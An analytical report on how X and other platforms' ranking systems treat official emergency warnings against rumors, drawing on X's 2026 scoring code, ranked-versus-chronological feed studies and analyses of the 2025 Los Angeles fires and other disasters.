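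Stanford researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared each user's ranked feed with posts from the accounts they followed. The ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's stated values (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, and the system counts the reply as interest. The study covered ordinary use, but an accusation that officials are hiding the death toll probably draws replies for the same reason.

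X's remedy was to raise the ranking of posts from people who follow each other, according to *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). Bier called the change a "15x boost" to the reply prediction and said it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

That may be good for ordinary conversation, but it does little for a sheriff's office, since few agencies follow residents back. If the arson rumor in the example came from a mutual follow, its score under the August weights would rise from 0.12 to 0.42, fourteen times the notice's score. The same boost would help a neighbor who posts "They're evacuating the Costco, we're leaving," if the model predicts a reply.

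### Repeated updates

During a fire, an agency may post every half hour, and the adjustments X makes after summing each post's score can work against those updates. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%, with a floor of 25%. This limits both a rumor account that posts thirty times and a busy fire department. If an early order has a higher predicted score than the update that replaces it, X lowers the update's score and leaves the order's unchanged.

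Many agencies post each update as a reply to their first post, which keeps the whole history in one place but can also make updates easier to miss. X multiplies the scores of replies and reposts from followed accounts by 0.75, the same factor it applies to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and it keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation. A follower could therefore see "Zone 4: prepare to leave" and miss the later reply, "Zone 4: leave now." Publishing each update as a new, separate post avoids both problems.

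Copying the same text into each new post may be risky too. Mick lists repeated text among the things X's system penalizes, even when an account repeats its own posts. A warning that states the current time and what has changed since the last one would be easier for residents to follow and less likely to look like spam.

X's last adjustment for variety weighs a post's score against its similarity to other posts in the feed. If the county, the sheriff and two television stations all post the same evacuation map, the adjustment could remove some of the copies. The reader loses nothing if the remaining copy is current.

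### Links, pictures and paid accounts

Many people who post for a living believe that X penalizes links. The Keyword repeats the common advice to put the link in a reply because a link in the main post may reduce its distribution. This has a definite drawback for a warning, since the reply takes the 0.75 factor and may not appear in the feed with the original post. The evidence that X penalizes links is much weaker. The 2023 rule about posts containing only a link belonged to the search and retrieval code, and the August 2026 formula includes a small positive weight for opening a link. The trained model could still predict fewer reactions to posts with links, so links might reduce distribution even without a rule against them.

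X has also built a rule that could greatly lower the scores of warnings, although it was switched off in early December. According to Mick, the rule would take 70% off the score of a post from an account the reader doesn't follow if the post gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. It is meant to catch what X calls "negativity." But people may well share an evacuation order without liking it, and the invented notice above has 50 reposts per 100 likes. If X turned the rule on without an exception for emergencies, the notice would lose most of its score among residents who don't follow the county.

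Asking people to share a warning may also backfire. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. For posts with the reply label, X says "Predicted replies are not counted" in ranking, and it treats shares the same way. A warning that ends with "please share" could lose the points that would otherwise rank it above a rumor. Mick couldn't confirm that the labels already affect ranking, because the final setting that controls this isn't in the public code.

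A warning that depends on a link will fail many readers, however feeds rank posts with links. In *Automation, Weather Warnings, and Social Media* (2013), Nate Johnson, a television meteorologist in North Carolina, noted that fewer than 6% of Twitter users clicked through. During a tornado outbreak that November, he found automated tweets that had exceeded the 140-character limit, so a forwarding service had cut them short and added a link to the rest. One left out Dearborn County, so even if it had appeared at the top of every feed, a resident reading it would not have learned that the tornado warning applied there.

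Some evidence about pictures comes from real emergencies. Eachus and Keim (2020), in *Content driving exposure and attention to tweets during local, high‑impact weather events*, studied tweets from a tornado outbreak and a flood in Louisiana in 2016. One author, a local meteorologist with about 2,700 followers, gave the study access to his own view counts. His photographs and posts about specific places were popular. In a comparison of two television weather accounts, warnings did best when they described both the threat and what to do about it.

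The study is small, covering three accounts in one television market, and it can't separate people's preferences from the effects of ranking. It describes Twitter as chronological, although Twitter introduced ranking that same year. Agencies still lose nothing by following the advice, because a map with street names and a clear instruction is good for residents anyway.

The newer formula gives video an advantage because it counts viewing time. Suppose the model predicts that a user will spend five seconds on the text notice and thirty on a video of the flames. At 0.004 per second, viewing time adds 0.02 to the notice's score and 0.12 to the video's. The blogger warns against treating these numbers as exact exchange rates, since the model's typical predictions also matter. But a video could still gain as much from viewing time as the rumor did from all its likes, reposts and replies.

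X's scoring may change again. In October 2026, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Rewarding completed reading could help a short official warning because it is easy to finish, but rewarding total viewing time would favor footage of the fire.

It is less clear whether paying for an account raises a post's rank. The 2023 code contained a boost for paying accounts, but the widely quoted figure of two to four times came from outside the feed's ranking formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments for August 2026, none of which depends on payment. A county has little reason to expect that buying a subscription will move its evacuation orders higher in the feed.

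### Reaching residents who don't follow the agency

X's scoring formula has no term for the number of likes a post already has, so a new warning doesn't start with a score of zero. Likes in the first minutes, which creators often say a post needs, matter before scoring, when X gathers posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. By Mick's reading, a post gains one new route to strangers at its first like and another at its 32nd.

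X also gives some new posts a temporary boost. In August, it could lift one post toward fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. By December, accounts with up to 50,000 followers qualified, which would cover many county offices. The boost lasts for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and X shows the post only to people who read its language. That should help a Spanish-language warning reach Spanish speakers. An evacuation map without text may not get the boost, because X can't tell what language it is in.

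Whether a user follows the agency makes a larger difference. If a post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, X multiplies its score by 0.75 and runs 26 extra checks to decide whether to show it at all. These include a spam filter that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more mistakes. Such a filter could wrongly flag a volunteer group that starts posting road closures rapidly, and the group's posts could then appear only in its followers' feeds.

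Being near the fire affects what a person's feed shows only indirectly, through what they tap and watch. A resident who starts tapping on posts about smoke may soon see more of them, but a tourist who arrived that morning and has been watching cooking videos gives the system no sign of interest in the fire.

### When the right response is to leave

The best response to an evacuation order is to put the phone down and go. In the engagement data, a resident who does this looks like someone who glanced at the post for three seconds and lost interest. A neighbor who stays to argue about the cause of the fire adds several minutes of viewing time and a dozen replies. If X trains its model on both, the model may learn to rank the argument above the warning, and an effective warning could then lower the ranking of the next one.

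But many people react before they leave. They send the order to their parents, repost it for the neighbors or ask whether their street is included. Research reviewed by Eachus and Keim found that people heavily shared advice on protecting themselves, and that those in a disaster's path preferred local posts they could act on. A study of six months of tweets found that people posted more on days with many tornado watches and warnings. Of more than 1.7 million accounts, 94% had used the word "tornado" fewer than three times, so most of the posts came from people who seldom discuss severe weather.

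This is a good reason not to assume that official posts score badly. In an ordinary week, hardly anyone shares a fire department's post about smoke detectors, but the same department's evacuation order may be the most shared post in the county. The invented probabilities above gave the notice and the rumor the same chance of a repost. If the notice had a 2% chance of being pasted elsewhere as a link and the rumor had none, the notice would score 0.43 under the August weights, compared with 0.12 for the rumor.

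Once either post gains a lead, its popularity can widen that lead. Suppose the rumor draws twice as many reactions per view as the warning, and each round's views are proportional to the previous round's reactions. If both posts start with equal views, the rumor gets twice as many views as the warning in the second round, four times as many in the third and eight times as many in the fourth. If the warning draws more reactions per view, its lead grows in the same way.

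In *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021) compared common recommendation methods by how much misinformation each one recommended. They used Twitter profiles and news items that fact-checkers or editors had labeled. One group of methods finds users with similar tastes, and another infers hidden patterns in what users have liked. A simulation like this can separate the effect of the method from the effect of an app's design, but it can't show what a particular platform did during a flood.

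The same paper reviews research showing that false news spreads faster and farther on Twitter than true news, and that the difference is larger for politics than for natural disasters. Results about political rumors may therefore overstate how much faster and farther a false flood report spreads than a true one.

### Expired warnings

A tornado warning may last only 45 minutes, and forecasters have complained for years that feeds show such warnings too late. Johnson noted in 2013 that James Spann, a television meteorologist with a huge online following, considered Facebook terrible for severe weather updates. In 2019, Dan Robinson, a member of the storm-chasing forum Stormtrack, deleted his Twitter account after the ranked timeline became harder to turn off, saying this ended the site's usefulness for real-time weather. Both men know the subject well, but neither complaint includes a count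 of late warnings.

X's code is firmer evidence that a feed can show warnings late, though it doesn't show how often this happens. Mick says posts leave the main feed after 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls a single cutoff too simple, because the limit depends on how the system found the post. Under a 48-hour limit, a 45-minute tornado warning would be out of date for more than 98% of the time the feed could show it. If thousands of people shared the warning during the storm, the model might keep predicting strong reactions after the storm had passed.

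A smaller delay arises because X can store a feed's scored posts and reuse them for three minutes. Someone who refreshes during that time may get posts from the same stored set and miss a warning issued since. That delay can matter when a tornado is already on the ground, though it hardly matters for a flood expected tomorrow.

The usual remedy for stale posts is an age penalty, which lowers a post's score as time passes. If a feed halves each post's score every six hours, the 45-minute tornado warning still has 92% of its original score when it expires. If the feed halves scores every 30 minutes, the warning has 35% left when it expires. But at that rate, an evacuation order still in force after six hours has lost more than 99.9% of its score, so no single rate suits both. None of the five adjustments in the August walk-through is a gradual age penalty, although the model may predict fewer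 reactions to older posts.

An expiration time is a better guide than a post's age to whether a warning is still in effect. Johnson recommended including one in the text whenever space allowed, so that late readers can see that the warning is over. A platform could also use the expiration time on each official weather warning to remove the post from feeds when the warning expires. This is harder with evacuation orders, because the county often can't say in advance when they will end. It lifts or extends them with another post, which then has to rank above the first.

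## Ranked against chronological feeds: official accounts, news and rumor

Several teams have measured how ranked feeds differ from chronological ones, mostly on Twitter and X in 2022 and 2023. Their studies looked at politics, either in ordinary months or around elections, and none examined the feeds of people in a disaster. One ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, but its subject was the 2020 US election.

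### Official accounts and news outlets on X in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues ran their X experiment from July to September 2023. They recorded both feeds for 784 people at the start and 599 at the end, far fewer than the 4,965 who completed the study. A language model then sorted the posts by type of account.

| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
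| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

News outlets lost more than half of their share, and nearly all of what they lost went to entertainers and activists. Liberal and conservative outlets lost about the same proportion, so political slant doesn't explain the drop.

Official accounts did about as well in ranked feeds as in chronological ones. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimated that ranking gave official accounts a gain of 0.4 percentage points (P = 0.055). If ranking made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eighteen. The 95% range calculated from those numbers runs from roughly zero to 0.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that X broadly demoted official accounts in the summer of 2023.

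This doesn't establish whether ranked feeds bury warnings, though. The category covers all official accounts, possibly including senators and embassies as well as sheriffs, so gains for politicians could offset losses for agencies. The share of posts also doesn't show how many people saw at least one official post, or whether that post was still current.

The experiment also shows that ranking can change a chronological feed by changing which accounts people follow. After seven weeks, participants whom the researchers had moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher. But the share of official accounts among those they followed didn't detectably change, so ranking doesn't seem to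 have led people to follow more agencies or drop the ones they had, at least over seven weeks.

### Why another study found losses for government accounts

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, got a less favorable result for official accounts. They reused the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Because more than three-quarters of those users leaned left, they matched each of the 188 right-leaning users with a similar left-leaning one. They counted how many of these 376 people had seen each account in each feed.

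Their statistical model covered 2,667 accounts, each followed by at least three of the 376 people. Of these accounts, 65 had Twitter's government label and 367 had its business label. Compared with unverified accounts, both groups lost viewers in the ranked feed, even after the researchers adjusted for politics, tone, number of followers and use of links and pictures. The evidence was strong for businesses (p < 0.001) and much weaker for government accounts (p = 0.04). Accounts that had bought verification showed no detectable gain or loss of viewers.

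The paper charts how much reach government accounts lost but doesn't give a figure. It does give a figure for the factor that helped accounts most, a reply or retweet from Elon Musk. Accounts he had replied to or retweeted reached on average 1.5 more of the 376 people in the ranked feed, or about four more per thousand.

The White House account had 25 fewer viewers in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. It wasn't among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, where the tenth had 32 viewers, so it must have lost at least 78% of its audience. The president's account, @POTUS, only slipped from 74 viewers to 68. The ranked feeds in this dataset contained fewer posts overall, and a typical account would have lost almost half its viewers for that reason alone, so the White House lost a larger share than expected and @POTUS a smaller one.

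This may explain much of the apparent conflict with the X experiment. Efstratiou and colleagues gave every account equal weight, while Gauthier and colleagues counted posts. Suppose chronological feeds contain 100 official posts, 50 from the president and 5 from each of ten agencies. If the ranked feeds contain 80 from the president and 2 from each agency, the post count is still 100, but each agency has lost 60% of its posts, so an average across accounts would show a large loss.

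The choice of unit and sample can reverse the result for one account. Across all 806 users, Milli and colleagues found 206 @POTUS tweets in the first ten places of the chronological feeds and 295 in the ranked feeds. In the politically balanced sample, Efstratiou and colleagues counted people instead of tweets and found that six fewer people saw the account in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones.

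The studies also used different methods to identify official accounts. The February data relied on Twitter's government label, while the summer study used a language model to classify accounts. Twitter also changed between the studies, limiting its blue check mark to paying subscribers on April 1, 2023, and becoming X in July. The results are also so close to the threshold of statistical significance that government accounts may have lost a little in February, or they may have lost nothing and the February result was chance.

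Politicians are a poor stand-in for emergency agencies in studies of ranked feeds, because candidates in close races write posts to get reactions, while most agency posts about flood gauge readings or road closures aren't written for that purpose. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran sock puppet accounts on Twitter around the November 2022 midterm elections. Posts by candidates and officeholders made up 2.9% of the chronological feeds and 5.4% of the ranked ones. Twitter's own large experiment had also found that ranking amplified politicians.

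These results provide little evidence about county fire departments. The model of the February data included only accounts followed by at least three of 376 people spread across the whole country, and hardly any county agency could have met that requirement.

### News, links and the age of posts

The drop in news is better established than any change for official accounts, because it appears in both the February and the summer data. The drop matters in emergencies because local newspapers and television stations pass on evacuation orders, often to people who don't follow the agency that issued them.

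Part of the fall comes from the choice of baseline. Reuters had 532 tweets in the first ten places of the chronological feeds and 14 in the ranked ones, and Milli and colleagues think news outlets lost so much mainly because they post so often. A reader who sees one Reuters story instead of ten on the same subject may not have missed anything important. But Efstratiou and colleagues counted how many people saw at least one post from an outlet, and for the Associated Press that number fell from 52 in the chronological feeds to 12 in the ranked ones. This 77% drop is much larger than the shorter ranked feeds would explain.

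Other accounts partly filled the gap. In the February data, for example, @rawsalerts, which posts breaking-news alerts and videos, appeared 68 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. A resident with a ranked feed might therefore still learn about a fire, but from an aggregator instead of a local newsroom that has checked with the sheriff.

Ranked feeds reduced links even more sharply than news. The first ten tweets averaged 0.40 links each in the chronological feeds and 0.11 in the ranked feeds. In the midterm data, about 21% of chronological tweets and under 4% of ranked ones linked to other websites. In *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (2021), Bandy and Diakopoulos had already found fewer links in the ranked Twitter feeds of eight sock puppet accounts.

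It isn't clear whether Twitter penalized links themselves, because news outlets post many of them and a feed that shows less news will also show fewer links. Still, in Efstratiou and colleagues' model, accounts that used more links lost viewers even after adjustment for the business label, and links did more harm than pictures. The researchers suggest that the system was meant to keep people on the platform. Whatever the cause, an agency that posted "Evacuation map here" with a link would have had reason to worry in 2023.

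Milli and colleagues also recorded how old each tweet was. The median tweet in the first ten places of the ranked feeds was 899 minutes old, or about 15 hours, compared with 92 minutes in the chronological feeds. Chronological feeds show newer tweets by design, so only the size of the gap is informative. Only 5% of the ranked tweets were less than about 18 minutes old, an average of one for every two feeds. A tweet about a 45-minute tornado warning would have been useful only if it was among those few very recent tweets.

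The median age of ordinary tweets shows that Twitter's ranking readily filled the top of a feed with posts from the day before, so being new didn't guarantee a warning a high position. We can't tell from that median whether heavy sharing would have lifted a real warning above day-old jokes.

### Anger and what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues showed each participant the tweets from both feeds, shuffled together, and asked about each one. Participants judged that 62% of the political tweets in their ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in their chronological feeds. The share expressing hostility toward the other political side was 44% in the ranked feeds and 37% in the chronological feeds. After reading the ranked tweets, participants also felt worse about that side.

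A claim that the governor let a town burn is both political and angry, so it would probably have done well in Twitter's ranked feed in 2023. An evacuation notice for Zone 4 is neither political nor angry. But these results compare kinds of tweets on ordinary days, and they don't show that a feed would rank the accusation above the notice during a fire, when many people badly want the notice.

Overall, users were about equally happy with both feeds, saying they wanted to see 65% of the ranked tweets and 63% of the chronological ones. But they rejected more of the political tweets in the ranked feeds (22%) than in the chronological ones (16%).

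The researchers then built a third feed from these answers. Each person had rated about twenty tweets, and the new feed kept the ten that the person most wanted, breaking ties at random. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked feed. It was also less partisan, but most of that drop came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed showed less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show people more of their own side's tweets.

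This is a modest improvement for politics, but it may not help with warnings. The survey asked whether people wanted to see tweets like a given one, not whether a tweet was useful or urgent. Someone in a dry year might well answer "no" to a flood warning. If people tend to reject posts from the other side, a feed built on their answers could also hide evacuation orders from a governor they dislike. The experimental feed drew from only twenty tweets, half of them already picked by Twitter's ranking, so the experiment can't show how such a feed would work on a full day's posts.

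### Rumors and unreliable websites

The midterm study is the only one of these comparisons that tracked specific rumors. From November 2 to 25, 2022, Duskin and colleagues had 18 automated accounts log in every morning and evening and save the first 50 tweets of each feed. Each account had started by following one Senate candidate, then followed other accounts that Twitter suggested or that its existing follows had retweeted. The accounts never liked or posted anything, so the ranking system had little data about them besides whom they followed.

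The researchers checked the tweets against a list of 135 false, misleading or unconfirmed stories about how the election was run, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie invalidates it. They also looked for links to websites that often fail fact-checks. The figures below show, for each type of content, the share of sessions in which an account saw at least one example.

| Whom the account mostly followed | Rumor, chronological | Rumor, ranked | Unreliable link, chronological | Unreliable link, ranked |
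|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users | 2.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| A mix, or nonpolitical users | 2.6% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 32.3% |
| Right-leaning users | 14.2% | 28.3% | 92.5% | 27.1% |

For accounts that followed mostly right-leaning users, ranking doubled the number of sessions with a rumor, from 34 of 240 to 68 of 240. For the other accounts, the researchers couldn't distinguish the changes from chance. All 240 of those sessions came from five accounts, so the exact doubling deserves little weight. The list also identifies tweets by the story they concern, and some of the tweets may have disputed that story.

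Ranked feeds contained far fewer links to unreliable websites, mainly because they contained fewer links of every kind. Across all 18 accounts combined, links to unreliable sites fell by 73%, while links to all other sites fell by 84%. Unlike the earlier columns, the last two might therefore make ranking look protective if read alone.

In many audits, researchers judge information by the website it links to, because checking thousands of claims takes too long. This is a problem for studying emergencies, because a false post saying that the dam has failed may contain no link. An audit of links would miss that post, and might show that the ranked feed improved information even while the rumor spread.

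Sorting posts by time does not automatically make a feed safer, because a chronological feed will deliver every false story posted by the pages a person follows. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and published the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). According to Duskin and colleagues' summary of the Facebook results, the ranked feed showed users a smaller proportion of content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but more from sources that shared their politics.

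Facebook's ranking may have looked better in that experiment than it usually was. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had a temporary measure in place around the election, which may have caused the drop in untrustworthy content. Bandy and Diakopoulos studied the same election using people's web browsing records. They found that Facebook overall amplified the reach of low-quality publishers, and that changes to its ranking reduced visits to them.

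The two findings are more compatible than they seem. If a temporary change to the ranking cut the reach of bad sources, a platform can use ranking to suppress them. With a chronological feed, it could do so only by removing posts. This favors ranked feeds in an emergency, but only if someone at the company changes the ranking in time.

### From ordinary months to a disaster

Findings that don't depend much on a post's subject are the most likely to hold in a disaster. Twitter's ranked feed showed older posts, less news and fewer links than the chronological feed in ordinary weeks. It also showed fewer links around an election, when interest in the news was high. At least some of these differences probably persisted during hurricanes. A resident of a threatened town in 2023 would probably have seen fewer posts from the local newspaper, and fewer posts linking to the evacuation map, in the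 ranked feed.

The finding that official accounts had a similar share of both feeds is much less likely to hold in a disaster. Heavy sharing of warnings could push their share of the engagement-ranked feed well above their share of the chronological one, while a surge of videos and arguments about the same event could push it below. We can't tell from the 2023 figures which effect would be larger.

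The midterm election is perhaps the closest of these cases to an emergency, because it was a public event with official instructions, false claims about them and a deadline. For accounts that followed mostly left-leaning users, ranking cut election posts from 30.5% of the feed to 24.9%, while showing them more posts by politicians. In a flood, ranking could similarly show people more posts by the governor but fewer about the flood overall. A researcher who recorded only the governor's posts would think that ranking had helped.

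The rumor result is harder to apply to emergencies because election rumors spread along party lines. Both feeds showed many more of them to accounts that followed right-leaning users. A false report about a burst levee, by contrast, may interest everyone in town equally. Claims that officials started a fire or are hiding bodies are more like election rumors, and ranking might well promote them to people already inclined to believe them.

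In the same study, whom an account followed affected the political lean of the authors it saw much more than which feed it used. On a scale from −1 for left-leaning authors to 1 for right-leaning ones, following mostly right-leaning users instead of mostly left-leaning ones shifted the average author's score by 1.54, while switching to the ranked feed shifted it by only 0.12. If anything like that holds for safety information, persuading residents to follow their fire department before the season would do more than persuading them to change feeds. But whom people follow may matter less than it used to. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) found that by the 2024 presidential campaign, about half of the tweets in users' feeds on X came from accounts they didn't follow.

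All of these X and Twitter comparisons also predate X's 2026 ranking model, so the earlier pattern with links may have weakened or disappeared. Results from 2023 are not enough to justify telling a county in 2026 that X will cut its audience.

Researchers could learn a little more from existing data. Milli and colleagues were collecting paired feeds when a major winter storm crossed the United States in late February 2023, and their data is open to other researchers. Someone could search it for blizzard warnings and compare where they appeared in each feed, without recruiting anyone. The sample is national, though, so few participants would have been in the storm's path. Gauthier and colleagues' summer data would be harder to use this way. Their second round of recording began around the time Hurricane Idalia hit Florida, but they released the data without the text of the posts to protect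 participants' privacy.

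## Official warnings and rumors in recent floods, fires and storms

Several teams have counted views, comments and topics during real fires, floods and storms, mostly on X and Facebook. None compared residents' ranked feeds with chronological ones, so their counts can show that other posts outnumbered warnings, but not that a platform demoted the warnings. Some of the counts are weak evidence even that warnings were outnumbered, because they include people far from the danger or measure reactions instead of views.

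### Alex Jones and the Los Angeles fires

The best-known figures come from a July 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that compared the broadcaster Alex Jones with news outlets and emergency agencies on X. They cover January 7 to 31, 2025, during the Los Angeles fires.

| Accounts | Posts counted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Jones | 44 false or misleading posts about the fires | 408.2 million |
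| Ten news outlets | Posts containing words such as "fire" or "Palisades" | 147.7 million |
| Ten emergency agencies | Every post | 32.8 million |

Jones claimed, among other things, that responders were confiscating food and that globalists had planned the fires. His posts averaged 9.3 million views and together got more than twelve times as many views as the agencies' posts.

If anything, the Center overcounted views of the agencies' and news outlets' posts about the fires. It counted all of the agencies' posts, including any that had nothing to do with the fires. It used a keyword search to find the news outlets' posts, and when its researchers checked a sample by hand, 24% of the posts the search had selected were about something else, while the search had missed only 3% of the relevant ones. If the same error rates apply to views, the news outlets' true total was about 116 million.

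The choice of accounts probably had the opposite effect. The news list has the Los Angeles Times and nine national or international outlets, including Newsweek and BBC News, but no Los Angeles television station. The agency list omits the National Weather Service's local office. The Center also chose Jones as a known "superspreader" of false claims and the agencies for the work they do. An account as prominent as his will usually draw a larger audience than a fire department's, even when there is no disaster.

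Comparing views on X also favors Jones to an unusual degree. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have banned him, so X accounts for much of his audience on large platforms, while the agencies had many other channels. Los Angeles County mistakenly sent one phone alert to nearly 10 million people, almost a third of the number of views the agencies got on X in 25 days.

The totals don't show when people saw the posts, either. A post on January 25 about who stood to profit from the fires can't have crowded out an evacuation order from January 8, but the comparison counts both. The researchers compared only totals, so they didn't measure speed, although the Center said in a press release, which MediaWell republished, that conspiracies "Spread Faster Than Life-Saving Alerts."

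### How 44 posts got more views than 300

In the same report, the Center studied 300 of the most-liked misleading posts about extreme weather on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X from April 2023 to April 2025. Those posts had 221 million views in total. Jones's 44 posts, from the same two years, had 408 million, so at least 187 million of his views must come from posts outside the 300.

The researchers assembled the two sets differently. For the 300 posts, they searched prominent climate deniers' posts for certain keywords, ranked the matches by likes and used an AI tool to flag likely falsehoods. Two people then confirmed each choice. The final set had 100 posts from X, 100 from YouTube and 100 from Meta's two platforms combined. The researchers found Jones's 44 posts partly through their main collection of X posts and partly by reviewing his 200 most-viewed posts during the fires.

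Ranking by likes could leave out a post that many people saw and few liked, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if the 100 posts from X had received all 221 million views, they would have averaged 2.2 million each, less than a quarter of Jones's average. Posts with four times the views would normally have more likes.

The keywords may have mattered more. The search behind the 300 posts included "LA fires" and "wildfire," but not "Palisades" or "fires" by itself, which the researchers did use to find news posts. It would have missed a post reading "They let the Palisades burn," while the review of Jones's most-viewed posts would have caught it. The AI tool may also have failed to flag some of his posts. Readers can't check because the report doesn't list the 44 posts with their view counts, but academic and nonprofit researchers can ask for access to the underlying data.

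### Followers and distance

The Center doesn't give separate follower counts for Jones or the agencies, only a combined total of 14 million for five accounts, including his. If Jones had fewer than 9.3 million followers, his average post must have reached people who didn't follow him, or reached some followers more than once. X's recommendations could have brought in non-followers, but so could reposts.

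Jones got about 124 times as many views as the average agency, which got 3.3 million. How much of that gap his followers explain depends on the missing numbers. If he had 20 times as many followers as the average agency and posted equally often, followers would account for roughly a factor of 20, leaving a factor of about six for sharing, ranking and the appeal of the posts. If he had 100 times as many followers, the remaining factor would be only about 1.2.

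Where viewers live matters just as much. About 3% of Americans live in Los Angeles County, so if views of Jones's posts were spread evenly across the country, about 12 million of them came from the county. The ten agencies would have matched that if 37% of their views were local, which is plausible for a sheriff and a fire department. In that case, Jones would still have had a startling audience for one conspiracy theorist, but county residents on X would have seen the agencies' posts about as often as his, rather than one-twelfth as often.

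People looking for help during these fires also used sources that the comparison leaves out. *Tales of the 2025 Los Angeles Fire* (2025) examined 1,002 links in Reddit posts about the fires. The most common destination was Watch Duty, an app whose volunteers and first responders monitor radio scanners and official sources. Official websites dominated the links about public health and safety. These recommendations don't show how many people read the sources, but they suggest that useful information circulated widely in at least one part of social media.

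### YouTube recommendations and verified accounts

The Center directly examined what a recommendation system showed only on YouTube. In April 2025, researchers opened each of the 100 misleading videos in their sample without logging in and recorded the top five suggestions in the "Up Next" panel. For 30 of the videos, at least one suggestion contained a false or misleading claim about extreme weather or climate change.

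This means that between 30 and 150 of the 500 suggestions, or 6% to 30%, were misleading. The test had no baseline, such as the suggestions next to 100 accurate videos on the same subjects, so we can't tell whether YouTube favored misleading videos or simply suggested more videos on the same topic as the one playing. The researchers also ran the test more than two months after the fires and started from misleading videos, so it doesn't show whether someone looking for an evacuation route in January would have found one.

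The figures on verified accounts have a similar problem. Verified accounts wrote 88% of the misleading posts on X, 73% of those on YouTube and 64% of those on Meta's platforms. On X, they received 99.8% of the views. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarized this as showing that verified users were the worst offenders. But the sample consists of heavily liked posts by well-known people and organizations, most of whom would probably have a badge whatever they posted. Testing the claim would require comparing these percentages with the share of equally popular accurate posts that came from verified accounts.

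The badge also means something different on each platform. YouTube gives it free to channels with at least 100,000 subscribers that meet its other conditions, so there it mostly identifies large channels. X sells it and advertises "prioritized ranking" as a benefit, although the scoring adjustments in its August 2026 code don't appear to depend on payment.

### Reactions and views in California

Chen, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires*, come closer to separating what people reacted to from what they saw. They collected 1.35 million X posts about wildfires from accounts in California between January 2016 and February 2025. A language model judged whether each post was positive, neutral or negative about the public bodies and officials it mentioned. The researchers then calculated the negative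 share of reposts about government in three ways. It peaked around the Los Angeles fires:

| How the researchers weighted the reposts | Negative share |
|---|---|
| Each user counts equally | 39% |
| By views | 50% |
| By likes, reposts and replies | 80% |

These figures imply that negative posts drew about four times as many reactions per view as the others, so a model trained to predict reactions could learn to favor them. But views didn't follow reactions very closely. If X had distributed views in proportion to reactions, negative posts would have received 80% of views. Their actual share was only about a quarter of the way from the 39% for users to 80%.

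Ranking may not have caused even that modest rise. Accounts with many followers may have been more negative than other accounts, in which case a chronological feed would also have given negative posts more than 39% of views. Negative posts can also be true and useful. A resident who complains that the evacuation order came too late may be right, and the complaint may prompt a neighbor to check whether an order covers their home.

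The study is better evidence about political argument than about warnings, partly because of its search terms. Chen and colleagues looked for posts containing "wildfire," "bushfire," "California fire," "CAfire" or "CALfire." A post such as "Palisades Fire: leave now" contains none of these terms, so the search may have missed many of the posts that mattered most to residents.

The kinds of posts that spread furthest also differed between disasters. During the lightning fires of August and September 2020, an eyewitness account got the most reposts (10,964), followed by a post from Governor Gavin Newsom (5,728), then posts from emergency-information accounts and established news outlets. In January 2025, the politician Bill Essayli wrote the two most reposted posts, with 13,739 and 12,100 reposts. The top posts from local news and scanner-style accounts still got 4,000 to 5,000 reposts, in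 a month when 99% of posts got about 12 or fewer. Politicians' posts may have outnumbered practical updates at the very top, but some of those updates spread widely too.

During severe fires, the tone of posts also worsened less for organizations than for individual officials. On a scale from −1 to 1, it fell from 0.19 in ordinary periods to 0.16 for organizations, and from 0.12 to 0.02 for individual officials. This is a reason to publish an evacuation order from the fire department's account and not only from a politician's, since fewer people are likely to turn the replies into an argument about the politician.

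### Reels and group administrators during Cyclone Alfred

Ex-Tropical Cyclone Alfred reached the coast of southeast Queensland, Australia, in March 2025. Pirasteh, Bahl and Marx (2025), in *Algorithmic Audiencing in Natural Disaster Response*, compared how different kinds of posts about the cyclone spread. They describe agencies' posts as containing a lot of information but getting little reach or engagement. Short visual posts, such as Instagram reels by local creators, reached many people but contained little information and weren't aimed at those most at risk.

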